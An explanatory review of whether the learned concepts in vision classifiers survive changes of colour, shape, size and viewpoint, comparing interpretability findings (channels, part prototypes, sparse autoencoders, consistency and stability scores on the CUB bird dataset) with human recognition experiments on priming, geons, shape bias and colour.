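# Do vision models' concepts survive changes of colour, shape, size and viewpoint, and how does this compare with human recognition?

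## What a visual concept is and what it means for it to stay the same

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a class, such as "school bus" or "white pelican". Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs, often describe the intermediate stages in terms of visual concepts, such as a wheel, the colour yellow or the head of a bird. If a report says that part of a network detects birds' heads, readers will expect that part to respond to a head of another colour, a head seen from behind or a head twice as large, because a person would recognise a head in each case. It responds only some of the time, and testing when it does requires carefully defined terms.

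### From pixels to activations

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Most work on this question uses convolutional networks (CNNs), which pass the grid through a series of layers. Each layer slides small filters, which are blocks of weights set by training, over the output of the layer below. At every position the network multiplies the numbers under a filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and usually replaces a negative total with zero. The results for one filter form a coarse grid called an activation map, in which each number, or activation, corresponds to a place in the image. A layer has many filters, and the map from each one is called a channel (many writers say "unit" or "neuron"). The final layers turn the maps into one score per class. Vision transformers, the other common type, cut the image into patches and carry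 a list of numbers for each patch, so their activations can also correspond to places in the image.

The concepts that a CNN's channels detect vary with the depth of the layer. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the channels of several CNNs with images in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. In AlexNet, an early CNN, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth.

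### The forms a concept can take

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different instances or contexts, whether or not people understand it. The definition therefore already includes some constancy. Where to find such units in a network is an open question.

The simplest candidate for a visual concept is a single channel. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a channel of the image classifier InceptionV1 that they take to detect dog heads in any pose. Bau and colleagues tested whether mixtures of channels would be as meaningful as single channels, using the 256 channels of the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of scenes. They rotated the layer at random, so that each new channel was a mixture of all the old ones. The network's classifications stay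 the same if its next step undoes the rotation, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%.

A direction is a weighted combination of channels. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per channel, so a single channel is a direction along one axis. Olah and colleagues treat directions as the basic unit. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), adding a "black and white" channel to a "mosaic" channel gives a direction for black-and-white mosaics. The article also reports that random directions often look meaningful, though less often than single channels do.

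Part prototypes belong to classifiers whose designers built the explanation in. In ProtoPNet, the network that began this line, each class has a fixed number of learned templates, ten in the usual set-up, and each template is meant to stand for one part of the object. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, set out the steps. The network slides the template over its last grid of activations and computes the squared distance between the template and the numbers at each place. It keeps the smallest distance, d, and converts it into a similarity,

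g = log((d + 1) / (d + ε)),

where ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. A perfect match gives a large g, and a distant one gives a g near zero. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. Training also forces each template to coincide with a patch of some training image, so the designers can show it as a picture: this part of the new bird looks like that part of a known one.

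A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. The motive is a suspicion that networks represent more concepts than they have channels, by letting concepts share channels. Given a list of activations x, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_encᵀ(x − b)), x̂ = W_decᵀ z + b,

as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) writes it. Here σ sets most entries of z to zero, b is a learned offset, and training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x. Each entry of z is one unit, and a row of W_dec gives the direction that belongs to it. The dictionary is long and its use is sparse: Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trained some with eight times as many units as x has entries, and in some let only ten be active at once. Parchami-Araghi,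 Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built such units into the classifier itself, and found among them a "wheel" unit in a late layer and a "yellow" unit in an early one. In one photograph the yellow unit supplied 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

A concept bottleneck model is trained on images that people have labelled with concepts. The network learns to predict those labels, and a final step computes the class from the predictions. Each unit's intended meaning is therefore known in advance, but the unit may not respond to that concept in the image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that the explanations from such models do not accurately reflect what the network computes.

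### Reading a concept from its strongest images

Channels, directions, prototypes and autoencoder units have no names. The usual way to name one is to run a large collection of images through the network, rank them by how strongly they activate it, and look at the top-ranked images. *DUNE* (2026) collects the regions with the strongest activation instead of whole images, so two regions of the same photograph can both be included.

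Bau and colleagues automated the naming. For each channel, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of image locations, kept the regions above it, and measured their overlap with the regions that people had outlined for each concept. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the area that the two covered together, a lenient threshold. As a check, they showed raters 15 images per channel with the strongest patches highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. For the fifth-layer channels that raters found interpretable, they accepted 71% of the automatic phrases and 91% of the phrases that other people had written.

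The collection of images limits what this method can find. If it contains no church towers, no channel can be identified as a church-tower detector. The evidence is also correlational, since anything that tends to accompany the real trigger will appear in the top images too. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes intervening on the unit instead, by feeding the network a blank white image, artificially raising the unit's activation, and having an attached language model describe the image. An older method in *Feature Visualization* starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation, so everything in the resulting picture is there because it contributed to that increase.

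That article shows how wrong a first interpretation can be. The optimised image for one InceptionV1 channel had eyes and downward curves, and looked like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers required several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The main thing they shared was the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated the channel showed a spoon with roughly the texture and colour of a dog's coat.

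### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A concept is *invariant* to a property, such as colour, if its activation changes little when that property changes but the thing shown stays the same. It is *selective* if it responds strongly to one thing and weakly to others. The made-up example below illustrates the difference, using three concepts' responses to a picture of a bird's red head, a copy in which the head is blue, and a picture of a wing.

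| Concept | Red head | Blue head | Wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head concept | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Bird-part concept | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Red-head concept | 10 | 2 | 1 |

The head concept and the bird-part concept are equally invariant to head colour, since the activation of each falls by one point when a red head turns blue. Of the two, only the head concept is selective for heads. The red-head concept is selective but not invariant to head colour. Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a unit that outputs 5 for every image is perfectly invariant. It is also hard to judge from the size of a drop alone, because activations have no common scale. A one-point drop is small for the head concept, whose activation differs by nine points between a red head and a wing, but it is as large as any difference in the bird-part concept's activations.

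Invariance is not always desirable. A unit that detects yellow should respond less when a yellow school bus is recoloured blue. *Curve Detectors* reports that the curve-detecting channels of InceptionV1 are invariant to brightness, texture and colour, but that each responds most to curves of a particular orientation and less and less as the curve turns away from it. A claim of invariance therefore needs to name the property that changes and, ideally, the range tested.

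*Consistency* is the degree to which the image regions that activate a concept show the same thing, by some stated standard. The standard may be a part label that people have placed on the image, or closeness in the features of another network. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) uses part labels and illustrates the idea with two prototypes for the yellow-billed cuckoo, one that stayed on the head across images and one that moved between wing, belly and feet. Consistency does not imply invariance. The red-head concept would score very well because whatever activates it strongly is a head, and the calculation need not include the blue heads it misses.

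*Stability* is the degree to which a concept stays on the same part when someone adds slight noise to the image. Huang and colleagues used both random noise and noise designed to disturb the prototype. They measured where the concept activates, not how strongly. A prototype that stays on the head is therefore stable even if its activation drops from 10 to 6, while one that moves from the head to the wing is unstable even if its activation holds at 9. The noise doesn't visibly change the bird's colour or pose, so stability is no evidence about what happens when those change.

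### Why the top images cannot settle it

If the nine images that most strongly activate a concept all show red heads, the concept may be narrow, or it may be broad with a slight preference for red heads. All three concepts in the table give their highest activation, 10, to a red head, so in a collection with enough red-headed birds they would have the same top images. The blue heads and wings that distinguish the concepts would rank lower, among images that nobody inspects.

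Varied top images are just as ambiguous, because they can show many appearances of one thing or several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* shows one InceptionV1 channel that responds to many kinds of ball, which looks like invariance to colour and surface pattern. Another channel in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for something these have in common and found nothing. The channel responds separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and one that stands for a single concept monosemantic. The choice between these labels can be arbitrary. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a unit for airplanes and airports, which one can count as two concepts or as the single concept "aviation". Filus and Pokuciński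 (2026) report that the field still has no agreed definition or measure of monosemanticity for autoencoder units.

Prototypes have a milder form of the problem. Nauta and colleagues show a prototype cut from a photograph of a white pelican and ask whether it stands for the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape, since the picture contains all three. The only way to tell is to change one of these features while keeping the others the same, and tests that do this are the best evidence on whether models' concepts survive such changes and how they compare with human recognition.

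### The label, the concept and the new object

A classifier can keep giving the same label even when the responses of its individual concepts change. Olah and colleagues rotated images that activated one curve detector, and its response faded as the detector for the next orientation began to respond. None of these detectors is invariant to rotation, but together they cover the full circle, so a later layer that uses all of them could return the same class throughout. The label can also change while a concept stays the same. For example, a head concept's activation may stay at 9 while a colour concept's drops to zero and the label switches to another species, quite possibly the right one. Accuracy on rotated or recoloured images is therefore weak evidence about any one concept inside the classifier.

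Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, distinguish two kinds of invariance by whether training included the object's class. *Trained invariance* is the ability to recognise new members of a familiar class across changes that training covered. For example, a network trained on dogs in many poses can recognise a new dog in those poses. *Online invariance* is the ability to recognise an object from an unfamiliar class under new conditions after seeing it in only one or a few. People have considerable online invariance, whereas most reported successes of CNNs are examples of trained invariance.

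Biscione and Bowers tested for online invariance by comparing networks' internal representations. They could not use the predicted class, because a network has no output for a class it never learned, and retraining it to add one might erase the invariance they wanted to measure. One test was to pick out, from five transformed objects, the one whose representation matched the target. Standard CNNs acquired strong online invariance to a change if their training included that change. However, the comparison uses the whole representation, so a few units could change a great deal without affecting the result much.

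This distinction also resolves part of a disagreement. Nauta and colleagues left size, position and angle out of their tests of prototypes because they considered CNNs with pooling (a step that merges neighbouring activations) already invariant to them, possibly with help from varied training images. Biscione and Bowers conclude from earlier experiments that CNNs are not invariant to scale, rotation or position by design. CNNs can learn invariance from varied training images, and this may be enough for a bird classifier that is only used on the 200 species it was trained on. But that the prototypes have this invariance is an assumption that would need to be tested.

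### The birds

Much of the evidence on parts comes from one dataset, CUB-200-2011, or CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes its 11,788 Flickr photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 photographs for most species. Five paid online workers per image marked the positions of 15 parts, such as the back, breast and eye, and the dataset uses the median position for each. Workers also answered 28 questions about each bird's visible attributes, and the answer options give 312 yes-or-no labels per image, including 15 for belly colour. The standard split has 5,994 images for training and 5,794 for testing.

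CUB's part labels let a researcher check automatically whether a concept is on the head or the wing. The birds fly, swim and perch behind branches, so pose and lighting vary widely. But birds of one species have similar colours, apart from differences of sex, age and season, and Huang and colleagues score each prototype only on test images of its own species. Even if a prototype stays on the head of every yellow-billed cuckoo, this test doesn't show whether it would stay there if the bird were blue.

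The networks in these experiments may also have already been trained on some of the test images. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which researchers commonly pre-train their networks, and that the overlap may include CUB's test images. Nauta and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, as did Huang and colleagues in their main comparison.

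## How people recognise objects and parts when colour, size and view change

Experiments show that some changes in how an object appears have no measurable effect on people's ability to recognise it, while others impair it badly. The effect of the same change can also depend on the task. Vision researchers nevertheless often treat human recognition as a fixed standard that models fail to reach. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), for example, overstate how uniform the results are when they write in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* that experiments consistently show people recognising objects, even new ones, despite changes in position, size and viewpoint.

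"Invariance" also has a weak and a strong sense in this research. It is weak if a person can see that two pictures show the same object, and strong if the change neither slows recognition nor causes more errors. Someone who recognises an upside-down chair after a moment's hesitation shows only weak invariance. Biederman (1992), in *Human Image Understanding*, remarks that casual viewing is enough to establish weak invariance, and that researchers had rarely tested the strong kind.

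### Familiar objects at another size or place

Naming a picture makes a person quicker and more accurate at naming it again later, an effect called priming. Irving Biederman and Eric Cooper used priming to find out what the visual system keeps from the first look. Participants named pictures of common objects, each shown briefly and then replaced by a masking pattern. Several minutes later they named a second block of pictures, in which some of the objects reappeared at a different size or in a different position relative to where the participant was looking. Biederman reports that moving an object sideways, up or down, or changing its size, did not reduce the priming. It should have done so if memory stored each object just as it had fallen on the retina.

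To check whether people had only practised saying the word "piano", the experimenters sometimes showed an upright piano in the first block and a grand piano in the second. The benefit was much smaller when the name was the same but the shape was different, so a good part of the priming was visual.

The early studies used line drawings, but Fiser and Biederman, in *Size invariance in visual object priming of gray-scale images*, also found that changing the size did not affect priming with grey-scale pictures of real objects. In *Invariance of long-term visual priming to scale, reflection, translation, and hemisphere*, they showed each picture for 185 milliseconds at 5 degrees to the left or right of the point of gaze, and reported that priming persisted when the picture moved to the other side. (These are degrees of visual angle, and a little finger at arm's length covers about one degree.)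 Knowlton, McAuliffe and colleagues, in *Visual Priming of Inverted and Rotated Objects*, measured how long a picture must stay on the screen for a person to identify it. Turning the picture made identification harder but left priming largely intact.

Biederman and Cooper got a different result with the same kind of pictures when they asked people whether they had seen a particular shape before, and told them to ignore its size. The new pictures mixed in with the old ones had familiar names but different shapes, so remembering the name did not help. *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects* (Biederman, 2001) reports that people did considerably worse when the size had changed, and that changes of position, mirror reflection and orientation had similar effects.

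Biederman and Cooper (2009), in *Translational and reflectional priming invariance*, conclude that one look at an object leaves two records, one independent of size and position and one that includes them. They add that this makes it hard to judge invariance from the activity of single neurons. An experimenter could record from a size-sensitive cell even though the person names objects equally fast at any size. The same difficulty arises with a single channel of an artificial network.

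All of these experiments tested whole, familiar objects. The participants had already seen pianos at many sizes and in many places, so the results are closer to trained invariance than to online invariance.

### New shapes after a single look

In *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, Han, Roig and colleagues (2020) tested online invariance by showing Korean letters to people who had never learned them. They flashed one letter for 33 milliseconds, too briefly for an eye movement, and then flashed a second, which was either the same letter or a distractor paired with it. Participants said whether the two matched, so guessing would give 50% correct.

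Changing the size of letters made little difference to accuracy. Ten participants viewing letters at the centre of their gaze scored above 85% both when the two letters were half a degree tall and when one was half a degree and the other two degrees. They still scored above 83% when the sizes differed tenfold, at half a degree and five degrees. The differences between same-size and changed-size trials were not statistically significant. With only ten participants, a small drop in accuracy could have gone undetected, but a large one would probably have shown up.

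Changing a letter's position could make it harder to recognise. After first seeing a letter at the centre of view, people still recognised two-degree letters well at 7 degrees from the centre, but their accuracy for half-degree letters fell significantly at 1 degree. They did worse overall when the first letter appeared away from the centre, particularly if the second then appeared at the centre. Accuracy fell less if the second letter appeared on the opposite side at an equal distance, where the eye's resolution is the same.

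Han and colleagues tested three native Korean readers at the farthest position used for each letter size, and the readers scored above 85%. The small letters were therefore legible to people who knew them, even though vision is blurrier away from the centre. This means the limit for people new to the letters was at least partly in recognising a newly seen shape in a different position. However, three people is a very small group, and a practised reader may need less detail to identify a letter.

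*What determines location specificity or generalization of transsaccadic learning?* describes two accounts of position tolerance. In the first, people store separate records of an object at different places and gradually link them, so tolerance grows with experience. In the second, they store one record without a position and transform what they see to compare with it. The benefit of familiarity fits the first account. The second alone would not easily explain why seeing a letter once at the centre helps so little in recognising it at a place where a practised reader can read it. Earlier experiments don't settle the matter. Han and colleagues cite one that found complete position invariance for animal-like shapes, and another that found it only under specific conditions.

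### What a part contributes

The experiments so far show which changes a memory of an object survives, but not what that memory consists of. To find out, Biederman and Cooper primed people with incomplete drawings. They removed half the lines from each drawing in one of two ways. In one set they deleted every other edge and corner from every part of the object, which left a sketchy version of each part. In the other set they deleted half the parts altogether. Each incomplete drawing had a complement containing exactly the missing lines.

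In the second block, participants named the complements in the first set as easily as the original fragments, although a fragment and its complement shared no edges or corners. They had therefore not relied on a memory of particular lines. In the second set, they named the identical half-object much more easily than its complement, and the complement no more easily than a different object with the same name. Seeing half of an object's parts therefore gave no visual help in recognising the other half. Biederman infers that the visual memory is of the parts and their arrangement, rather than the individual lines or the whole object, but he allows that other explanations were still somewhat viable.

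Cooper and Biederman also showed people an object's largest part alone, in the same orientation and proportions, just before the whole object appeared. This produced no priming compared with showing nothing or showing a part that didn't belong to the object. Biederman's explanation is that the part lacked its relations to the other parts, such as being on top of one or larger than another.

These human experiments come closest to the part concepts of a vision model, but a head detector in a network responds to the head itself, while Biederman and Cooper measured what parts contribute to naming a whole object. We therefore can't infer from their results how readily a person picks out a head at another size or in another colour.

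### Turning an object in depth

If people recognise objects from their parts, each part must look similar from different sides, as Biederman (1987) proposed in *Recognition-by-Components*. He suggested that the visual system divides an image at its deep concavities into simple volumes such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. He called these volumes geons and argued that no more than 36 kinds were needed. A desk lamp, for example, might be a cone on a thin cylinder on a flat disc.

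Geons are useful because people can tell them apart by properties that hardly depend on viewpoint, which Biederman calls nonaccidental. For example, a straight edge looks straight from almost anywhere, and a curved edge usually looks curved. Metric properties, such as the length of a cylinder relative to its width, change in the image as the object turns. The theory therefore predicts that turning an object in depth will impair recognition only a little when the object differs from others in its geons, but a great deal when it differs only in lengths and angles.

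The rival, view-based theories hold that people store the particular views they have seen, and that recognition gets harder the more a new view differs from the stored ones. The main evidence came from artificial objects such as bent paper clips. People were slower and made more errors when a clip appeared at an unfamiliar angle, and this effect shrank as they learned more angles. Tarr argued in *Rotating objects to recognize them* that people align the object they see with a remembered view, which takes longer the farther apart the two are.

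Biederman objects that paper clips lack the information people normally use, because they all have the same kind of parts and differ only in the angles between segments. Biederman and Gerhardstein (1993) tested this by replacing the middle segment of each of ten drawn clips with a different geon. With the original clips, error rates had been so high that response times were of little use. With the geons in place, Biederman reports, response times rose by one second per 5,000 degrees of rotation, or about 18 milliseconds for a quarter turn.

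Tarr and Bülthoff (1995) replied that this worked only because the set was small and familiar, so participants could learn which feature to look for. Biederman and Bar (1999) answered with a matching task in which each sequence appeared only once, so participants could not know what to expect. Participants saw two rendered objects, each made of two parts, one after the other and judged whether they were the same regardless of orientation. On half the trials the objects differed in one part, either in a nonaccidental property, such as a straight cylinder becoming a curved one, or in a metric property, such as its length. The experimenters chose the two kinds of difference to be equally easy to spot when the orientation did not change.

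After rotations averaging 57 degrees, errors in detecting the nonaccidental differences rose by only 2%, while errors in detecting the metric differences rose by 44%, which left people below chance. This is strong evidence that rotation affects some shape information far more than other shape information for new objects that people have seen once. The change was to a single part, although participants compared whole objects.

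Hayward and Tarr (1997), and Tarr and colleagues in 1997 and 1998, found that rotation impaired recognition even of objects with distinctive geons. If part descriptions were fully independent of viewpoint, rotation should have had no effect. Biederman accepts that small effects are common, including in his own experiments, and offers several explanations. One is that in some studies the distinguishing part was hard to make out, so a participant might not see clearly whether it was curved. Another is that when the second picture is identical to the first and in the same place, nothing on the screen changes, so a participant can answer "same" without recognising anything. This makes the unrotated trials artificially fast and exaggerates the effect of rotation. Biederman and Bar shifted the second picture on every trial to remove that clue, and the apparent effect of rotation fell greatly.

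His third explanation draws on the two kinds of memory from the priming studies. Biederman and Bar (2000) imagine an experiment in which tables always appear to the left of a central point and chairs to the right. People could do well by using position, but few would take this as evidence about how the mind represents the shape of a chair. Likewise, people might do worse when an object is rotated because they remember the viewing conditions as well as a viewpoint-independent shape. This is possible, and the difference between naming and old-new judgements gives it some independent support. But this explanation also makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any remaining effect of rotation to memory of the viewing conditions.

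By 2001 the two sides disagreed less about the facts than their language suggests. Biederman notes that even view-based theorists find that a change of view impairs recognition less when objects have distinctive geons, and that Hayward and Tarr had by then given up the idea that people mentally rotate such objects to match them. He also agrees that a large enough turn changes an object's description, because it hides some parts and reveals others. From behind, a bird's bill and both eyes may be hidden, so under both theories the bird should be harder to recognise. Biederman thinks people probably rely on metric detail to recognise faces, which share the same parts in nearly the same arrangement.

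The choice of objects explains much of the original disagreement over whether recognition depends on viewpoint. Tjan and Legge (1998), in *The viewpoint complexity of an object recognition task*, note that the viewpoint-independent results came from line drawings of new objects made of geons. The viewpoint-dependent results came from objects such as wire shapes, flat invented characters, synthetic animals, doll-like figures and faces. Most researchers had looked for the explanation in the visual system, whereas Tjan and Legge looked at how much the task itself depends on viewpoint.

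One experiment with monkeys suggests that a single cell can be sensitive to viewpoint and still carry information about the kind of part. Vogels, Biederman and colleagues showed macaques the two-part objects from the matching study and recorded from neurons in the temporal lobe. Replacing a geon changed a cell's firing more than changing a metric property did, although it altered the image slightly less. Biederman also reports that a cell's response to rotation was correlated with its response to metric changes but not with its response to a change of geon. A drop in a cell's activity after a rotation therefore doesn't show that the cell has lost information about the kind of part.

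### Shape and the names of new things

Studies of children learning words provide evidence that people favour shape over colour and texture. Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) introduced a task that developmental psychologists have used widely since. As Pereira and Smith describe it, an experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object and says "This is a dax!" The child then says which other objects have the same name. Two- and three-year-olds systematically choose objects of the same shape, as do adults. *The relative contribution of shape and colour to object memory* adds that the children follow shape rather than colour or texture.

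This preference, known as shape bias, varies in strength with age. Pereira and Smith report that children of 12 to 18 months attend to shape less systematically in naming tasks, and that attention to shape grows between 18 and 30 months. Children learn many object names during those months, so learning words may contribute to the bias. The task doesn't show whether a child attends to shape for its own sake or takes it as a clue to what kind of thing a dax is.

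Later writers dispute how fixed the preference for shape is. *Square bananas, blue horses* argues that shape's role in recognition depends on the object and the task. The word-learning experiments also test only how far children extend a new name, not whether they recognise a familiar object whose shape and colour conflict. A child who calls both a blue object and a red one a "dax" has shown that colour doesn't determine the name, but she may still see and remember the difference.

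### When colour helps

Adults can recognise many objects without colour, as they did when they named the uncoloured line drawings in the priming studies. *The relative contribution of shape and colour to object memory* cites Biederman and Ju, among others, for the finding that people rely heavily on shape to name an object, categorise it and confirm what it is.

*Differential affection of the visual information sub-streams in a patient with visual agnosia* describes a patient, AC, who had difficulty recognising objects by sight after brain damage. Healthy participants identified every object in the experiment, with or without its natural colour. AC identified every naturally coloured object after a marked delay, but only 15% of common objects with their colour masked. He said he was using hues and gradients of colour. This shows that colour can help identify objects when shape processing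 fails, and that healthy people can do without it. But the healthy participants' perfect scores cannot show whether missing colour made the task slightly harder for them.

More sensitive measures do find an effect of colour, and its size depends on the object. Psychologists call an object colour-diagnostic if people strongly associate it with one colour, as they do a banana but not a car. *The use of conceptual components in language production* describes a classification task that Tanaka and Presnell used to examine this effect, in which two written nouns appeared, followed two and a half seconds later by an object with a strongly associated colour. Their colour-diagnosticity hypothesis holds that colour should speed recognition of objects such as bananas but have little or no effect for objects such as cars.

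Wrong colours can harm recognition more than missing ones, because they suggest a different object. *Coding of Visual Object Features and Feature Conjunctions in the Human Brain* reports an earlier finding by Naor-Raz and colleagues that people recognise objects with a characteristic colour faster in that colour and more slowly in others. A purple banana has the same outline as a yellow one, so people would recognise both equally fast if they used only the outline.

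The strictest form of the hypothesis, that colour helps people recognise only colour-diagnostic objects, seems to be wrong. According to *Square bananas, blue horses*, Bramão and colleagues combined 35 experiments in a meta-analysis and confirmed that colour improves recognition, mostly for colour-diagnostic objects but also for others. Human recognition is therefore not fully colour-invariant, even for objects that people can easily name from a line drawing.

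How much colour helps recognition also depends on what people have to decide. In *The Color "Fruit"*, Lewis, Pearson and Khuu (2013) showed participants a colour associated with a fruit, then tested whether this helped them recognise the fruit. It helped most with the most colour-diagnostic fruits, and when participants had to identify the specific fruit rather than just its category. An orange and a lime are both round citrus fruits, so colour is much more useful for telling them apart than for recognising that either is a fruit. The benefit also depended on the image containing coarse detail.

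In all of these colour experiments, people identified whole objects. Changing the colour of one part may or may not change an object's identity, so we could not use a small effect of colour on naming a whole bird to predict how easily people find a blue beak.

### Naming a bird and naming a species

The same picture can be labelled an animal, a bird, a sparrow or a chipping sparrow. Psychologists call the middle level, such as "bird" or "dog", the basic level. *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking* explains that members of a basic-level category tend to share a global shape and parts, and that people usually recognise objects at this level first. People are faster to confirm that a picture shows a dog than that it shows an animal or a beagle.

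Colour invariance is an advantage at this level. Birds may be red, blue, brown or white, so a person who required a certain colour before saying "bird" would miss most of them. Birds share a head, a bill, wings and a tail in roughly the same arrangement. Line drawings preserve that arrangement, so it makes sense that people can name birds from them.

Naming a bird's species takes more than its overall shape, because similar species share that shape. The yellow-billed cuckoo and the black-billed cuckoo, for example, have much the same build but differ in bill colour, among other things. Treating the two bill colours as equivalent is the right degree of colour invariance for recognising a bird, but too much for recognising a yellow-billed cuckoo. Other cues also help. Biederman suggests that people tell similar birds apart in a field guide by nonaccidental differences in small regions, rather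 than by comparing the exact proportions of the whole bird.

With practice, birdwatchers, car enthusiasts and dog judges initially recognise things in their own field at a more specific level than other people do, which *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking* calls a downward shift. *Beyond perceptual expertise* describes expert object recognition as an acquired skill in telling apart similar members of a category. A novice can therefore ignore the bill's colour in a photograph and still recognise a bird, while a birdwatcher may need that colour to identify the species.

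Classifiers trained on CUB have to tell 200 bird species apart, as birdwatchers do. A prototype that responds to a yellow bill but stops responding when the bill is changed to black may be doing what the species label requires. But if its designers describe it as a bill detector, the lack of response is evidence against that description, because people recognise a bill in either colour.

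## Scoring whether a concept lands on the same labelled part

Before testing whether a supposed bill detector still works on a black bill, researchers can check whether it lands on bills at all. CUB's part labels make this easy. Huang and colleagues turned the check into a score for part prototypes, which several later papers also report. By this measure, most prototypes in the best-known part-prototype network land on different parts in different images.

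### Prototypes that learn from species labels alone

Part-prototype networks learn without part labels. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and Tao (2018) trained ProtoPNet with only a class label for each image. To shape the prototypes, one term in the training objective rewards the network when each training image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class, and another penalises it when patches lie close to prototypes of other classes. The weights that turn prototype activations into class scores start at 1 for a prototype's own class and at −0.5 for all the others, as Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) explain in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*.

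A prototype can satisfy all of this without matching the same part in every photograph. It might match the tail in some and the belly in others if the network represents the two patches similarly. It might also match the background instead of the bird. Chen and colleagues noticed that some prototypes did this, and they proposed pruning them after training.

The penalty for resembling other species also works against invariance. Huang and colleagues give the example of a chipping sparrow prototype that tends to match the wing but must not match the field sparrow's almost identical wing. The easiest way to meet both demands may be to respond to a small difference in marking or colour. If so, training has made the prototype narrower than "wing", and calling it a "wing detector" is misleading.

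### From the strongest point to a score

The consistency score starts with one prototype and the test images of its species. For each image, the researcher enlarges the prototype's activation map to the size of the image, finds the highest point, and centres a box of 72 by 72 pixels on it. The next step is to list the marked parts inside the box. Let o_i(x) be 1 if part i is in the box for image x, and 0 if it is not. Averaging over the n test images of the species gives

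a_i = (1/n) Σ_x o_i(x),

which is the share of images in which the box contains part i. The prototype counts as consistent if the largest of these shares is at least 0.8. For a network with M prototypes, the consistency score is the proportion that pass:

S_con = (1/M) Σ_j 1[max_i a_i(j) ≥ 0.8].

Here a_i(j) is the share for prototype j, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

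For example, a network might have just two prototypes and 30 test images of their species, about the number that CUB provides. The head prototype's box contains the beak in 26 images, and the wing prototype's box contains the same wing in 23. No other part appears more often in either prototype's boxes. The shares are 26/30 = 0.87 and 23/30 = 0.77, so only the head prototype passes the threshold and the consistency score is 50%. The plain average of the two shares is 0.82. If the wing prototype's box had contained that wing in one more image, the consistency score would have risen to 100%, but the plain average would have risen by less than 0.02.

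The threshold can reverse the ranking of two networks. A network whose two prototypes land on their parts in 30 and 23 images scores 50%, with an average of 0.88. If another network's prototypes each land on their part in 24 images, it scores 100%, although its average is lower, at 0.80.

The stability score compares each image x with a copy, x + ξ, to which the researcher has added slight noise. In the main results the noise is random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Writing o_j(x) for the whole list of parts in prototype j's box, and n_j for the number of test images of its species, the score is

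S_sta = (1/M) Σ_j (1/n_j) Σ_x 1[o_j(x) = o_j(x + ξ)].

This score has no threshold. If noise leaves the list unchanged in 24 of 30 images for the head prototype and in 18 of 30 for the wing prototype, the network's stability is the average of 80% and 60%, or 70%.

Stability is stricter about small movements than consistency. Consistency requires only that one part stays in the box, so the peak can move from the beak to the crown without lowering the score if the forehead remains inside. Stability requires the full list of parts to match, so a shift of a few pixels counts as a failure if it drops the nape from the box. Oddly, the stability formula also counts a background prototype as perfectly stable if its box lies on a branch away from the bird, because the list of parts is empty before and after the noise.

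### The scores on CUB

Huang and colleagues scored five existing designs and their own model on CUB, using five backbones (the pre-trained CNNs that supply the activations). Of the designs that followed ProtoPNet, ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and ProtoPool lets species share them. Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from several pieces that can shift relative to one another to allow for changes of pose. TesNet adds constraints that organise the space the prototypes lie in. The table gives the lowest and highest result across the backbones, in per cent.

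| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

Fewer than a third of ProtoPNet's prototypes passed, even on its best backbone. Huang and colleagues concluded that a few attractive pictures of prototypes are unreliable evidence, and noted that other researchers had applied the ProtoPNet design in new fields with only such pictures to support it. These figures don't describe current networks, but they matter for reading older work. When a paper that uses ProtoPNet calls a prototype a head detector based on one or two images, the label would probably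 fail this test.

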